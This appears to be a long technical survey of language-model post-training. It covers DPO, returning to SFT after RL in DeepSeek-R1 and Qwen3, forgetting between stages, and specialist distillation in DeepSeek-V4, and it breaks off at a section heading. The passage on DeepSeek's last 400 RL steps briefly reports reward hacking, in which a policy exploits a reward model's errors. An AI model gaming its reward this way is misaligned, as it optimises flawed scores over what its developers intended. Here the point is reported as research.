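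Developers still train on human or model preferences after dropping DPO. Timbers points out that they now include these preferences as a reward within RL, often through a reward model. RL can then use new samples to improve both checkable answers and subjective quality. This removes one of the main reasons for a separate preference stage, which was that a checking program could not assess tone or helpfulness.

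Nathan Lambert offers a different explanation in the same discussion. OLMo 3's SFT data came largely from Qwen and DeepSeek models, whose writing is far from what Ai2's base model would produce. SFT on such data leaves what he calls rough edges, which DPO helps smooth. Larger developers increasingly generate SFT data with their own RL-trained models. Lambert hypothesizes that because this data is cleaner and more on-policy, DPO has less to fix.

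The hypothesis fits Tulu 3. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the responses in its new synthetic SFT datasets, and the DPO stage then raised the 8B model's average score by about 4 points. It would also explain why Ai2 kept benefiting from a stage that others had given up. But Lambert presents it as a guess, and neither he nor Timbers cites an experiment that tests it. Researchers could test it directly by fine-tuning two copies of one base model, one on another model's responses and one on responses from its own RL-trained version, and comparing how much DPO improves each. If Lambert is right, DPO should improve the first copy clearly more than the second.

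Timbers suspects that fashion played a part, citing Nemotron 3 Super. That model's gain from preference training came from an RLHF stage at the end of a series of RL stages. This is evidence that preference training can still help after RL on checkable tasks, which is also where Llama 4 put it. It is much weaker evidence about offline DPO, which trains on fixed pairs.

The two explanations can both be true. Better SFT data may have reduced the benefit of DPO, and developers may have dropped it without measuring the benefit that remained. A published ablation from one of the large recipes could show which mattered more, but the Interconnects review mentions none.

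A separate DPO stage is easier to justify for a small team than for a large one. A company that already runs large-scale RL can add another reward to it, while a DPO stage would add the work of preparing more data and evaluating another checkpoint. A team without such a system can use DPO to improve its model substantially with few resources. Lambert therefore still expects DPO to work well for people building a first recipe, even if experts look down on it.

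He also expects DPO to work with verifiable outcomes, where a program determines which response is better, and thinks researchers neglect the idea because it is less intellectually appealing. Qwen2.5 had used DPO with checked answers in 2024. In the mathematics experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues, DPO on checked answers roughly tied with GRPO when the responses were constantly updated, so the loss function itself is a weak reason for leaving DPO out.

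## Returning to supervised fine-tuning after reinforcement learning

Reward models and checking programs cannot teach a reasoning model everything an assistant needs, so DeepSeek and Alibaba both returned to SFT partway through RL. Their recipes for DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) and Qwen3 (May 2025) follow the same outline: a small SFT stage, RL on problems with checkable answers, a second SFT stage with broader data, and RL on a broader range of prompts.

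The second SFT stage could overwrite what the model learned in the first RL stage. Both companies therefore included answers from rejection sampling in the new SFT data, so that the model would keep training on behaviour it had learned through RL. Research on forgetting helps explain why this choice of data matters.

### DeepSeek-R1's four stages

DeepSeek wanted to keep the reasoning ability of R1-Zero, its experiment with RL alone, without the mixed languages and poor readability. It first sampled R1-Zero's solutions to thousands of problems and kept those that were correct and readable. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a natural, conversational style. A language model then rewrote more examples in the same way, and people checked the results. The company says its motive was mainly commercial, because users find first-person reasoning more engaging.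 It also warns that this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should.

The cold start trained DeepSeek-V3-Base on these examples. The first RL stage then used GRPO with checkable rewards, as for R1-Zero, and added a reward for reasoning in the target language. This reward is the share of words in the reasoning that belong to that language, so if the target is English and 90 of 100 words are English, the reward is 0.9.

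The KL penalty could not have preserved the cold-start style on its own. DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest checkpoint every 400 steps, so after the first replacement the penalty no longer measured distance from the cold-start model.

The second SFT stage combined reasoning answers from rejection sampling with other data, including writing and software engineering tasks. DeepSeek says it relied on supervised data for tasks without a reliable reward, and ran RL on them for only a few hundred steps. The last stage applied RL to reasoning problems and general requests.

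| Stage | Starting weights | Resulting model | Fault that the stage addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold-start SFT | DeepSeek-V3-Base | Dev1 | R1-Zero's mixed languages and hard-to-read reasoning |
| Reasoning RL | Dev1 | Dev2 | Weaker reasoning than R1-Zero's |
| SFT on reasoning and general data | Probably DeepSeek-V3-Base | Dev3 | Limited skill at writing and other general tasks |
| RL on all kinds of prompt | Dev3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Responses that were not yet helpful or harmless enough |

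The interpretation of the results depends on which weights the second SFT stage started from. If DeepSeek restarted from the base model, Dev2 passed on its reasoning only through its written answers, so Dev3 could not forget, in the usual sense, what Dev2 had learned. If DeepSeek instead continued from Dev2, the same scores would show how well the model retains the effects of RL after more SFT.

### Gains and losses at each stage

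The version of *DeepSeek-R1* published in *Nature* gives scores for all three intermediate models. It reports 77.9% for R1-Zero on AIME 2024, higher than the 71.0% reported in January. In the table, CNMO is a Chinese high-school mathematics competition, GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions, and C-Eval tests knowledge in Chinese. AlpacaEval 2.0 and ArenaHard are preference benchmarks in which a model judges the responses.

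| Benchmark | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| IFEval, instruction following | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| Aider-Polyglot, code editing | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
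| C-Eval | 92.8 | 85.7 | 91.9 | 86.4 | 91.8 |

Dev1 scores 18.9 points lower than R1-Zero on AIME. It was trained from the base model, not from R1-Zero's weights, so the gap is not forgetting. The base model scored 15.6%, and fine-tuning on a few thousand rewritten solutions raised that to 59.0%. DeepSeek attributes the gap to the small size of this cold-start dataset. After training on the same examples, Dev1 scored 25 points higher than R1-Zero on IFEval.

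Reasoning RL then recovered 15 of the lost AIME points, but it barely changed the IFEval score and lowered the ArenaHard score by 3.8 points. RL on checkable problems therefore did little to improve the qualities an ordinary user would notice.

The second SFT stage improved instruction following by 6 points and code editing by 19, and it did little harm to math performance. Dev3 scored 0.5 points lower than Dev2 on MATH-500 but 4.1 points higher on AIME, which is a little more than one problem on a 30-problem test. Scores fell mainly on tests of knowledge and reading, by 5.5 points on C-Eval, 2.4 on DROP, and 3.3 on SimpleQA, which tests short factual answers.

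The final RL stage recovered all of these losses except a tenth of a point on C-Eval. C-Eval scores were about 86% after each SFT stage and about 92% after each RL stage. RL can only reward answers that the model already produces, so the knowledge was probably still in the weights and SFT had made the model less likely to use it correctly.

The last stage improved preference scores most, by 25.5 points on AlpacaEval and 16.7 on ArenaHard, while AIME rose by only 1.7. DeepSeek explains that most of the reasoning training had already taken place in earlier stages.

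R1 never matched R1-Zero on CNMO or GPQA Diamond. After two SFT stages and two RL stages, it was still 9.3 and 4.3 points behind, respectively. Making the reasoning readable may have reduced accuracy somewhat, and DeepSeek found that the language reward lowered performance slightly. But R1-Zero also had 10,400 RL steps devoted entirely to reasoning, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap is due to readability and how much to the different amount of RL.

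### Preference rewards in the last 400 steps

The final RL stage ran for 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek added general prompts and preference rewards only for the last 400. It found that training longer against the preference reward could lead to reward hacking. Unlike a checking program, a reward model is reliable only on responses similar to its training data. Adding the preference reward last leaves fewer steps for the policy to learn to exploit the reward model's errors, and no later RL steps build on any bad behavior that results.

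DeepSeek's helpfulness reward model scored only the final summary, so it did not directly reward reasoning that merely sounded convincing. The safety reward model scored the whole response, because harmful content can appear in the reasoning too.

To train the helpfulness model, DeepSeek had DeepSeek-V3 compare the two responses in each pair four times, in random order. DeepSeek kept 66,000 pairs whose scores differed clearly on average, and balanced the lengths of the preferred and rejected responses across the dataset. It trained the safety model on 106,000 prompts with responses marked safe or unsafe.

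The ArenaHard gain warrants some caution. DeepSeek-V3 made these comparisons using ArenaHard's own prompt format for judges, so the final RL stage optimized something close to what the benchmark measures. AlpacaEval also uses a model as judge, and part of its gain could come from preferences that model shares with DeepSeek-V3. The 5.2-point gain on IFEval is easier to interpret, because a program checks whether each response follows the instructions.

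DeepSeek documents reward hacking but published no scores for a run that used preference rewards from the first step. Using them for only 400 steps was a practical choice for one model and one pair of reward models. A team with better reward models might be able to use them for longer.

### Qwen3's four stages

Alibaba had an additional reason for returning to SFT. It wanted one model that could either reason at length or answer immediately, so that developers would not have to deploy two. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes four stages for the flagship models, which have 235 billion and 32 billion parameters. (The smaller models learned from the larger ones instead.)

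| Stage | Starting weights | Training material | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-reasoning cold start | Base model | Filtered solutions, mostly from the earlier model QwQ-32B | Teach basic patterns of reasoning |
| Reasoning RL | Cold-start model | 3,995 problems with checkable answers | Make the reasoning more accurate |
| Thinking mode fusion, by SFT | Reasoning RL model | The model's own reasoning answers and varied direct answers | Add the ability to answer without long reasoning |
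| General RL | Fused model | More than 20 kinds of task | Improve instruction following, mode switching, tool use and style |

For the cold start, Alibaba removed questions that an earlier model could answer without reasoning, since they might teach the new model to guess. It also removed solutions that were wrong, repetitive, inconsistent or based on guesswork. The team preferred to use as few examples and training steps as possible, because too much SFT could limit what RL would achieve later. This concern is consistent with Kang and colleagues' Qwen3-4B results, in which better scores after SFT often brought no gain after RL.

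Alibaba chose problems for reasoning RL that were new to the model, as hard as possible but still learnable, and spread over many subfields. It trained the model with GRPO and kept the model's entropy stable or steadily rising. Over 170 steps, the 235-billion-parameter model's AIME 2024 score rose from 70.1% to 85.1%.

The fusion stage continued SFT from the RL-trained weights. To protect the model's reasoning, Alibaba had it answer the cold-start questions again and selected reasoning examples from the new answers by rejection sampling. The training data combined these examples with direct answers on programming, mathematics, translation, creative writing and other subjects. A flag in the prompt indicated which kind of answer to give, and the direct answers contained an empty reasoning section so that both had the same format.

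Learning both modes also enabled the model to answer from unfinished reasoning, so a user can stop the reasoning after a set number of tokens. Alibaba had not explicitly trained this ability.

General RL rewarded the model for switching modes reliably, which the fusion stage could not do with examples alone. It also trained the model to call tools over several turns. The rewards came from three sources: rules for format and other exact requirements, a model that compared answers with a reference, and a reward model, trained on human preferences, for open-ended responses. Unlike DeepSeek, Alibaba does not describe holding the preference reward back until the final steps.

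### Costs of the later stages in Qwen3

The finished 235-billion-parameter model scored 85.7% on AIME 2024 with reasoning turned on, compared with 85.1% at the end of reasoning RL. For this model and test, neither fusion nor general RL caused a visible loss.

Some of Qwen3-32B's benchmark scores fell after the last two stages, a loss Alibaba accepted to make the model more versatile. With reasoning on, the final model scored 81.4% on AIME 2024 and 65.7% on LiveCodeBench, above QwQ-32B's 79.5% and 62.7%. QwQ-32B is an older model with different training, so this comparison does not show how well Qwen3-32B would have done without those two stages.

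An average would hide the compromise in the larger model, because turning reasoning off lowered some scores sharply and barely affected others. Its AIME score fell from 85.7% to 40.1% and its LiveCodeBench score from 70.7% to 35.3%. IFEval hardly changed, at 83.4% with reasoning and 83.2% without, and Arena-Hard rose slightly from 95.6% to 96.1%. For many ordinary requests, then, the fusion stage let users get an answer of similar quality with much less computation.

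### Later models and a different place for fusion

Not all of Alibaba's later releases need a fusion stage. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 has no switch between modes, and that the default prompt template for Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking always turns reasoning on. The paper cites the second model's card for its RL algorithm, Group Sequence Policy Optimization, which Alibaba credits with making RL more stable and efficient.

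The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) gives the training order for Alibaba's vision-language models. SFT comes first, with separate data for thinking and non-thinking models, followed by distillation from a stronger teacher, reasoning RL and general RL. Qwen3 had an SFT stage between the two RL stages, but Qwen3-VL does not. Training separate thinking and non-thinking models removes the main reason for that stage, although Alibaba did not publish a comparison showing whether removing it improved the results.

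A recipe can also combine the modes before RL. The *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes separate SFT for direct answers and for reasoning, a merge of the resulting models, further SFT to teach the merged model when to use each mode, and finally RL. The merged model might confuse the two modes and reason at length when it should answer directly, so the team included both a reasoned and a direct response to the same prompts. These examples differed in mode but not in subject.

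This order avoids SFT after RL, but A.X K1's RL stage covers only instruction following. The recipe had no gains from reasoning RL to lose, so it does not show that Qwen3 could have done fusion before reasoning RL without a loss.

### Why each method can undo the other

SFT and RL can interfere with each other because they have different objectives. SFT raises the probability of the supplied responses, regardless of the reward they would earn. RL raises the probability of high-reward responses, which may not resemble the SFT examples. Niu, Bai and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this for both orders in *On the Non-decoupling of Supervised Fine-tuning and Reinforcement Learning in Post-training*.

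For RL after SFT, they assume that SFT has made the model match its data exactly. RL then reaches the best solution to its objective, with the SFT model as the reference. As in the derivation of DPO, that solution multiplies each response's probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and then normalizes. Taking the logarithm of the new probabilities and averaging over the SFT data gives the change in SFT loss:

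$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\pi_{\text{RL}}) - L_{\text{SFT}}(\pi_{\text{SFT}}) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\log \mathbb{E}_y\!\left[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\right] - \mathbb{E}_y\!\left[\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right]\right]$$

Here $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ and $\pi_{\text{RL}}$ are the models before and after RL, and $y$ comes from the SFT data. The change cannot be negative, because the average of an exponential is never smaller than the exponential of the average (Jensen's inequality). It is zero only if all the SFT responses to a given prompt earn the same reward.

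Suppose half the SFT answers to the pen question show the working and get a reward of 1, while the other half state only the number and get 0. Before RL, the model gives each kind a probability of 50%, and the SFT loss is 0.69. With $\beta = 1$, RL raises the probability of the worked answer to 73% and the loss to 0.81. With $\beta = 0.1$, the probability of the number-only answer falls almost to zero and the loss rises to 5.00.

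The example also shows the limits of the theorem, since a higher SFT loss does not mean a worse assistant. The loss rises here because the model has stopped giving the worse answer, which is the purpose of the RL stage. The proof also starts from a model that already fits the SFT data perfectly, so changing its probabilities on those prompts by any method would raise the loss. InstructGPT's team had already found that people could prefer models whose loss on held-out demonstrations was rising.

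Niu and colleagues first prove a limit on how much SFT after RL can raise the average reward. If SFT moves the model by an average KL divergence of at most $B$, and rewards lie between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$, the increase is at most $R_{\max}\sqrt{2B}$. With $R_{\max} = 1$ and $B = 0.02$, the gain is at most 0.2. This limits what a light SFT stage can add but does not imply that it does harm. They also prove a stronger theorem, that SFT can leave a lasting reduction in reward.

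The proofs assume that both stages use prompts from the same distribution. In DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, the second SFT stage adds new kinds of prompt, and the second RL stage changes the rewards. Niu and colleagues also observed both effects in experiments, but only with Qwen3-0.6B and one dataset of grammatical acceptability judgments. Their results support measuring both objectives after every stage, but are weak evidence of how much a large reasoning model would lose.

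### Why the model's own answers help

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a measurement that predicts forgetting. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, trying many settings for both SFT and GRPO, and tested the resulting models on six unrelated benchmarks. GRPO preserved earlier abilities better than SFT, and a KL penalty cannot explain the difference because they did not use one.

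They also trained a small image classifier on a task where several outputs counted as correct, so that they could run training to completion. In that experiment, the KL divergence between the starting and final models on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 71% for the language models. The size of the weight changes explained only 34% to 58% of the variation in the small experiment, depending on how they measured it.

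Two further experiments separated the effect of the training method from that of the data. A version of RL that trained only on correct samples, without lowering the probability of wrong ones, preserved earlier abilities about as well as GRPO. SimPO, which used both good and bad responses from outside the model, behaved more like SFT. RL's advantage therefore came mainly from training on the model's own responses. SFT on data from an RL-trained model matched RL's balance between learning and forgetting.

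The paper's mathematics supports using rejection sampling when returning to SFT, because keeping only the correct samples produces the distribution closest to the current model among all distributions that are always correct. If the model answers a question correctly with probability $p$, the KL divergence of this filtered distribution from the model is $-\log p$. This is 0.22 for a question the model gets right 80% of the time and 2.30 for one it gets right 10% of the time.

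This helps explain why Qwen3 retained its reasoning ability fairly well through the fusion stage. The reasoning examples came from the RL-trained model itself, so SFT on questions it usually solved would have changed it very little. The direct answers were new behaviour and needed a larger change, but the flag in the prompt let the model keep the two kinds of answer separate. Training on another model's reasoning answers would have tested this explanation, but Alibaba did not publish such a run.

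Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they have not explained why a larger KL divergence on a new task damages old abilities. They did not test the largest models or RL that learns from older samples. They studied a single training stage applied to an instruction-tuned model, not a sequence that alternates SFT and RL, so applying their result to Qwen3 is an inference.

### How much SFT overwrites in practice

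*SRFT* found that SFT after RL gave worse results on every benchmark, and explains this partly through entropy. During SFT on an RL-trained model, entropy stopped changing after about 90 steps, which the paper interprets as a reduced capacity to learn. This need not contradict the experience of DeepSeek and Alibaba, which used rejection-sampled answers to preserve reasoning and followed the second SFT stage with more RL, whereas the *SRFT* experiment ended with SFT.

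*Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) reports that SFT changed the weights much more than RL in every layer, and suggests that the larger changes overwrite the smaller ones. By the same reasoning, RL could overwrite SFT if it made the larger updates. This explanation is plausible, but *RL's Razor* found that large weight changes could occur without forgetting and small ones could cause it. The change in the model's outputs is probably a better warning sign of forgetting than the change in its weights.

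A stage that concentrates on one skill can cause large losses in others. *ACLArena* (2026), a study of training agents in several stages, reports that a fine-tuning method called SDFT raised a multi-step search score from 25.0 to 38.0. But it lowered the score on a telephone customer-service test from 45.9 to 21.7, and the IFEval score from 84.8 to 53.6.

Niu and colleagues conclude that developers should treat SFT and RL as one optimization problem. Several methods combine them in a single stage, for example by adding their losses, but the results are mixed. *The Synergy Dilemma of Long-CoT SFT and RL* (2025) describes alternating the two while training vision-language models, using SFT only on questions the model never answered correctly. The resulting model was a compromise between what SFT and RL achieved separately.

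*SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found a clearer advantage for separate stages. On Llama-3.1-8B, two mixed methods never exceeded 30% of the possible training reward in 500 steps. RL after a full SFT stage started at about 60% and continued to improve. Running SFT and RL at the same time therefore does not necessarily produce a better model, even if they interfere with each other.

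### Using SFT to steady RL in Limite 1B

Limite 1B, a one-billion-parameter mathematics model from the company Paradigma, returns to SFT for a different reason. In *Limite 1B*, Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues (2026) describe RL runs that improved quickly and then collapsed. They used learning rates of 1 × 10<sup>−5</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>−5</sup>, instead of the more usual 1 × 10<sup>−6</sup>, and made many updates from each batch of samples because generating long solutions took a lot of compute. The model in training moved far from the version that had generated the samples, which made the updates less reliable.

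Before RL, the team trained the base model on a stronger model's token probabilities and then applied a short DPO stage. The first RL run made an average of 19 updates for each version of the model that generated samples. It collapsed, and the team kept the checkpoint from update 213. For the second run, the team reduced the average to 9 and kept the checkpoint from update 179. That run also collapsed, after little improvement.

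A lower learning rate would have required more RL updates for the same progress, and each update took a lot of compute, so the team ran two short SFT stages instead. The data focused on areas of mathematics where the model was weak, with solutions from larger Qwen models. It also included a small number of proofs, and solutions from the RL-trained model to limit how far SFT would change it.

After each SFT stage, Prignano and colleagues averaged the new weights with those from before the stage. They say that SFT made the model more likely to find a correct answer in several attempts, but less coherent when sampling its own solutions. Averaging kept some of the new ability while restoring some of the earlier behaviour. A third RL run then started from the second averaged model.

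| Benchmark | After DPO | First RL | Second RL | SFT and averaging* | Third RL* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 83.5 | 87.5 | 87.4 | 91.4 | 94.0 |
| HMMT February 2026 | 62.4 | 73.0 | 72.3 | 80.8 | 83.6 |
| Apex Shortlist | 21.8 | 33.4 | 32.1 | 43.4 | 50.8 |
| BeyondAIME | 52.3 | 65.3 | 65.3 | 72.4 | 74.3 |
| ArXivMath May 2026 | 15.4 | 25.1 | 24.1 | 23.5 | 25.1 |

*Scores in percent. For the columns marked with an asterisk, the model could write up to 126,976 tokens, compared with 61,440 for the others.*

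The SFT stages appear to have helped more than the second RL run, but the higher limit on response length complicates the comparison. On AIME 2026, the model's answers after the second RL run averaged about 18,400 tokens even with the higher limit. Few were likely to need more than 61,440 tokens, so the limit probably accounts for little of the 4-point gain. On the harder Apex Shortlist problems, average length increased from about 32,400 tokens to 54,200 after SFT, and the higher limit may have contributed more.

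Prignano and colleagues did not publish matching runs that continued RL from the second checkpoint at a lower learning rate or used SFT without averaging. The third run also introduced a value model. The team attributes the final improvement to the combination of the value model, the targeted SFT and the averaging, but its results do not show how much each contributed.

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a similar use of SFT. Its method, Annealed-RLVR, inserts SFT when accuracy in an RL run is very low and then resumes RL. The SFT examples move the model away from a poor solution that RL alone was unlikely to leave. Averaging also helped the overtrained model in *When RL Fails after SFT*, where it was applied before RL began, so it can limit the effect of SFT either before or after an RL stage.

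## One reinforcement stage, several, or separate specialists

The DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 recipes each apply RL first to reasoning, then to a broader range of prompts. Developers now also train models on tasks such as searching the web, calling tools and repairing software over many steps. They can cover all these domains in one mixed RL stage, cover them in successive stages, or train a specialist for each domain and then combine the specialists into one model.

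DeepSeek has used all three arrangements since 2024. Nvidia, Xiaomi, Z.ai and others all worried that a model can lose one ability while it gains another, but they chose different remedies.

### DeepSeek's recipes from 2024 to 2026

| Model | Date | Training after the base model |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek LLM | January 2024 | SFT, then DPO |
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | SFT, then GRPO on reasoning, then GRPO on human preferences |
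| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | SFT, then one GRPO stage |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Specialists, SFT on data they wrote, then one mixed GRPO stage |
| DeepSeek-V4 | April 2026 | Specialists, then on-policy distillation |

DeepSeek found that DPO improved DeepSeek LLM's open-ended writing but made little difference to its scores on standard benchmarks. For V2, DeepSeek replaced DPO with GRPO and ran it twice, first on mathematics and programming and then on human preferences. Early experiments had shown that skill in mathematics and programming kept improving with longer training, and separate stages let DeepSeek extend that training without also extending the preference training.

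V3 returned to a single RL stage. The review *DeepSeek* (2025) says the company used GRPO to save memory and speed up training, but that doesn't explain why one stage replaced two. Part of the reason may be that V3 learned much of its reasoning during SFT. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes transferring patterns of checking and reflection from an R1-series model to V3 while controlling the length and style of V3's answers. Finbarr Timbers, in Interconnects, traces the specialist stages of later recipes to this report.

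For V3.2, DeepSeek trained six specialists from the same base model, in mathematics, programming, logical reasoning, general agent tasks, agentic coding and agentic search. In an agent task, the model works through many steps with tools. The specialists then generated SFT data for the final model. DeepSeek reports that a model trained on this data was only slightly weaker than the specialists, and that RL closed the remaining gap. Willison's blog post on the release, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), quotes the company as describing "thousands of steps of continued RL training" after this distillation. The technical report, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), places the final model level with GPT-5 on reasoning benchmarks but behind the best closed models on complex tasks, and identifies the post-training recipe as something to refine.

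### Forgetting across successive stages

DeepSeek merged the RL stages for reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences into one because, according to *DeepSeek-V3.2*, a model trained on them in separate stages can forget one while it learns another.

In a stage that rewards only human preferences, nothing corrects the model if its mathematics gets worse, whereas a mixed stage still includes mathematics problems. While the model solves nearly all of them, most GRPO groups contain only correct answers and provide no training signal. If accuracy slips, more groups contain both correct and incorrect answers, and training on those groups pushes accuracy back up.

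DeepSeek did not publish a version of V3.2 trained with successive RL stages, so the size of the loss it avoided is unknown. Other developers have seen similar losses. Xu's (2026) online review of four recipes describes trade-offs in which RL on mathematics shortens reasoning and harms open-ended writing, RLHF weakens strict instruction following, and RL on tool use lowers scores in science and mathematics. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning stage also slightly lowered its ArenaHard score.

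Nvidia drew a different conclusion from training its own models with Cascade RL, a method that takes one domain after another. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* that a stage in one domain rarely lowers the scores reached in earlier ones and may even raise them. Successive stages also let a team choose learning settings and a sequence of problems to suit each domain, rather than compromise across all of them.

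Yang and colleagues add that separate stages save computing time, because answers within one domain have similar lengths and take similar times to check. Suppose a batch of mathematics answers takes 2 minutes and a batch of software tasks takes 30. In separate stages, 100 steps on each take 3,200 minutes. If every batch is half mathematics and half software, covering the same samples still takes 200 steps, but each one lasts 30 minutes, for a total of 6,000. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the Korean company Upstage, describes an asynchronous system that avoids most of this waiting. One group of processors keeps generating answers while another trains on those that have finished. A team with such a system saves less time by separating the stages, though it has to train on slightly outdated samples.

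Both companies may be right about their own recipes. Shenfeld and colleagues found that RL on a model's own samples tends to preserve earlier abilities, so one or two more stages may do little damage, but small losses can add up over many stages. Nemotron-Cascade 2 covers a much broader range of domains than its predecessor, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that scores can fall when a model trains in increasingly complex environments. They recover the lost performance through on-policy distillation, using the best intermediate checkpoint in each domain as the teacher. They also train some domains together, if the domains interfere little with one another and their answers have a similar format and take about as much work to check.

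Nvidia also post-trained the same base model with a different recipe to make Nemotron 3 Nano, so the two models can be roughly compared. Nemotron-Cascade 2 scores higher on nearly every benchmark, including LiveCodeBench v6 (87.2 against 68.3) and IFBench, a test of instruction following (82.9 against 71.5). It scores lower on BFCL v4, a test of tool calls (52.9 against 53.8). Yang and colleagues credit their combination of Cascade RL and distillation, but the two models also had different SFT data, so the effect of the RL stages cannot be isolated from these scores.

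Two other recipes with successive stages put general behaviour last. Z.ai trained GLM-5 on reasoning, then agent tasks, then general requests. Interconnects says the recipe also includes distillation across stages, in which earlier checkpoints serve as teachers for the later model, as in Nemotron-Cascade 2. Nvidia ended Nemotron 3 Super's RL stages with RLHF. Moonshot instead trained Kimi K2.5 on programming, vision, reasoning and agent tasks jointly, so at least one leading open recipe still used mixed RL in 2026.

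### Specialists and their student in DeepSeek-V4

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) largely follows V3.2's post-training but replaces the mixed RL stage with on-policy distillation. Each specialist starts from the base model and goes through SFT on data from its own domain, then GRPO with that domain's prompts and rewards. The domains include mathematics, programming, agent tasks and instruction following.

Separate training lets DeepSeek use settings that would conflict in a single run. V4 offers three levels of reasoning effort, and DeepSeek trained separate specialists for them, with different length penalties and context limits. For tasks without a simple check, the model scores responses against a written rubric, and RL trains it both to generate responses and to score them. DeepSeek says this needs only a small set of human annotations.

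One student then learns from more than ten specialists. The student writes its own answers, and the specialists supply their probabilities for each next token in those answers. The loss is

$$L_{\text{OPD}}(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i}\big)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the student, $\pi_{E_i}$ is the $i$-th specialist, $N$ is the number of specialists, and $w_i$ is that specialist's weight, which usually reflects its importance. This form is a reverse KL divergence because the average is taken over the student's probabilities rather than the teacher's. It penalizes the student for assigning high probability to tokens that are unlikely under the teacher, but adds little penalty if the student assigns almost no probability to some of the teacher's less common alternatives.

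Suppose the student is answering the question about pens and has written "Twelve pens are four lots of three, so they cost £". To keep the example small, assume only three tokens can follow.

| Next token | Student's probability | Mathematics specialist's probability | Log of the ratio | Contribution to the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.90 | −0.59 | −0.29 |
| 24 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 2.08 | 0.83 |
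| 6 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.07 |

Each contribution is the student's probability times the log of its ratio to the specialist's. The contributions sum to 0.61, which is the divergence at this position. If the mathematics specialist has a weight of 1, and a second specialist with a divergence of 0.20 has a weight of 0.5, the loss at this position is 1 × 0.61 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.71. In practice the student learns selectively from the specialist relevant to the task, so a question about pens would mainly involve the mathematics specialist.

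For the mathematics specialist alone, the update lowers the score of any token whose log-ratio is above the average of 0.61 and raises the score of any token below it. The size of the change is also proportional to the student's probability for the token. The score of "24" therefore falls, the score of "8" rises by nearly the same amount, and the score of "6" hardly changes. Distillation gives the student a correction at every token, whereas RL with a checked answer gives a single reward for a response of several thousand tokens.

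### The full vocabulary and the sampled token

Earlier methods usually compared student and teacher only on the token that the student had sampled. They treated the log of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's as an advantage and passed it to existing RL software. In the example, the sampled estimate of the divergence is −0.59 with probability 0.5, 2.08 with probability 0.4 and 0.69 with probability 0.1. Its average is the correct 0.61, but its standard deviation is about 1.26, twice the divergence itself. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that the sampled method has high variance and often makes training unstable. Summing over the full vocabulary removes this source of noise, although the student's answers are still random samples.

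The full sum is hard to handle because V4's vocabulary has more than 100,000 tokens and each teacher may have trillions of parameters. DeepSeek therefore saves only the output of each teacher's last hidden layer and reconstructs the probabilities during training. It also sorts the samples by teacher, so that only one teacher's output layer is in memory at a time. Reflection, an American developer, also stores hidden states for its model Beam. According to the *BEAM MODEL TECHNICAL REPORT* (2026), the full-vocabulary version takes roughly as long to run in Beam's training as the sampled one.

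*Turing LLM Post-Training* (2026), from the Chinese car maker XPeng, partly tests DeepSeek's argument. XPeng combined four specialists into a 20-billion-parameter student model and compared several losses. The table shows the percentage of each specialist's improvement over the shared SFT model that the student recovered. Calibration here means dividing each specialist's losses by their standard deviation and capping the largest ones, so that no specialist dominates just because its losses are bigger.

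| Tokens compared at each position | Mathematics | Code | Instructions | Agent tasks | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sampled one | 77.5 | 78.3 | 98.4 | 114.2 | 92.1 |
| Teacher's 32 likeliest, no calibration | 89.4 | 91.4 | 97.6 | 110.6 | 97.2 |
| Teacher's 32 likeliest, calibrated | 83.0 | 95.1 | 98.4 | 122.0 | 99.6 |
| Teacher's 16 likeliest, calibrated | 94.1 | 100.9 | 90.2 | 114.4 | 99.9 |
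| Teacher's 64 likeliest, calibrated | 82.5 | 82.3 | 90.2 | 118.1 | 93.3 |

Comparing 32 tokens worked better than comparing only the sampled token, mainly in mathematics and code. But comparing 64 tokens worked worse than comparing 16, which is hard to explain if comparing more tokens always helps. The gap between 16 and 64 is also larger than the gap between the sampled token and the uncalibrated 32, so some of these differences may be due to chance or other settings. XPeng's results support comparing more than the sampled token, but they don't establish that a team needs all 100,000, because this comparison did not include the full vocabulary.

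### Whether distillation beats mixed RL

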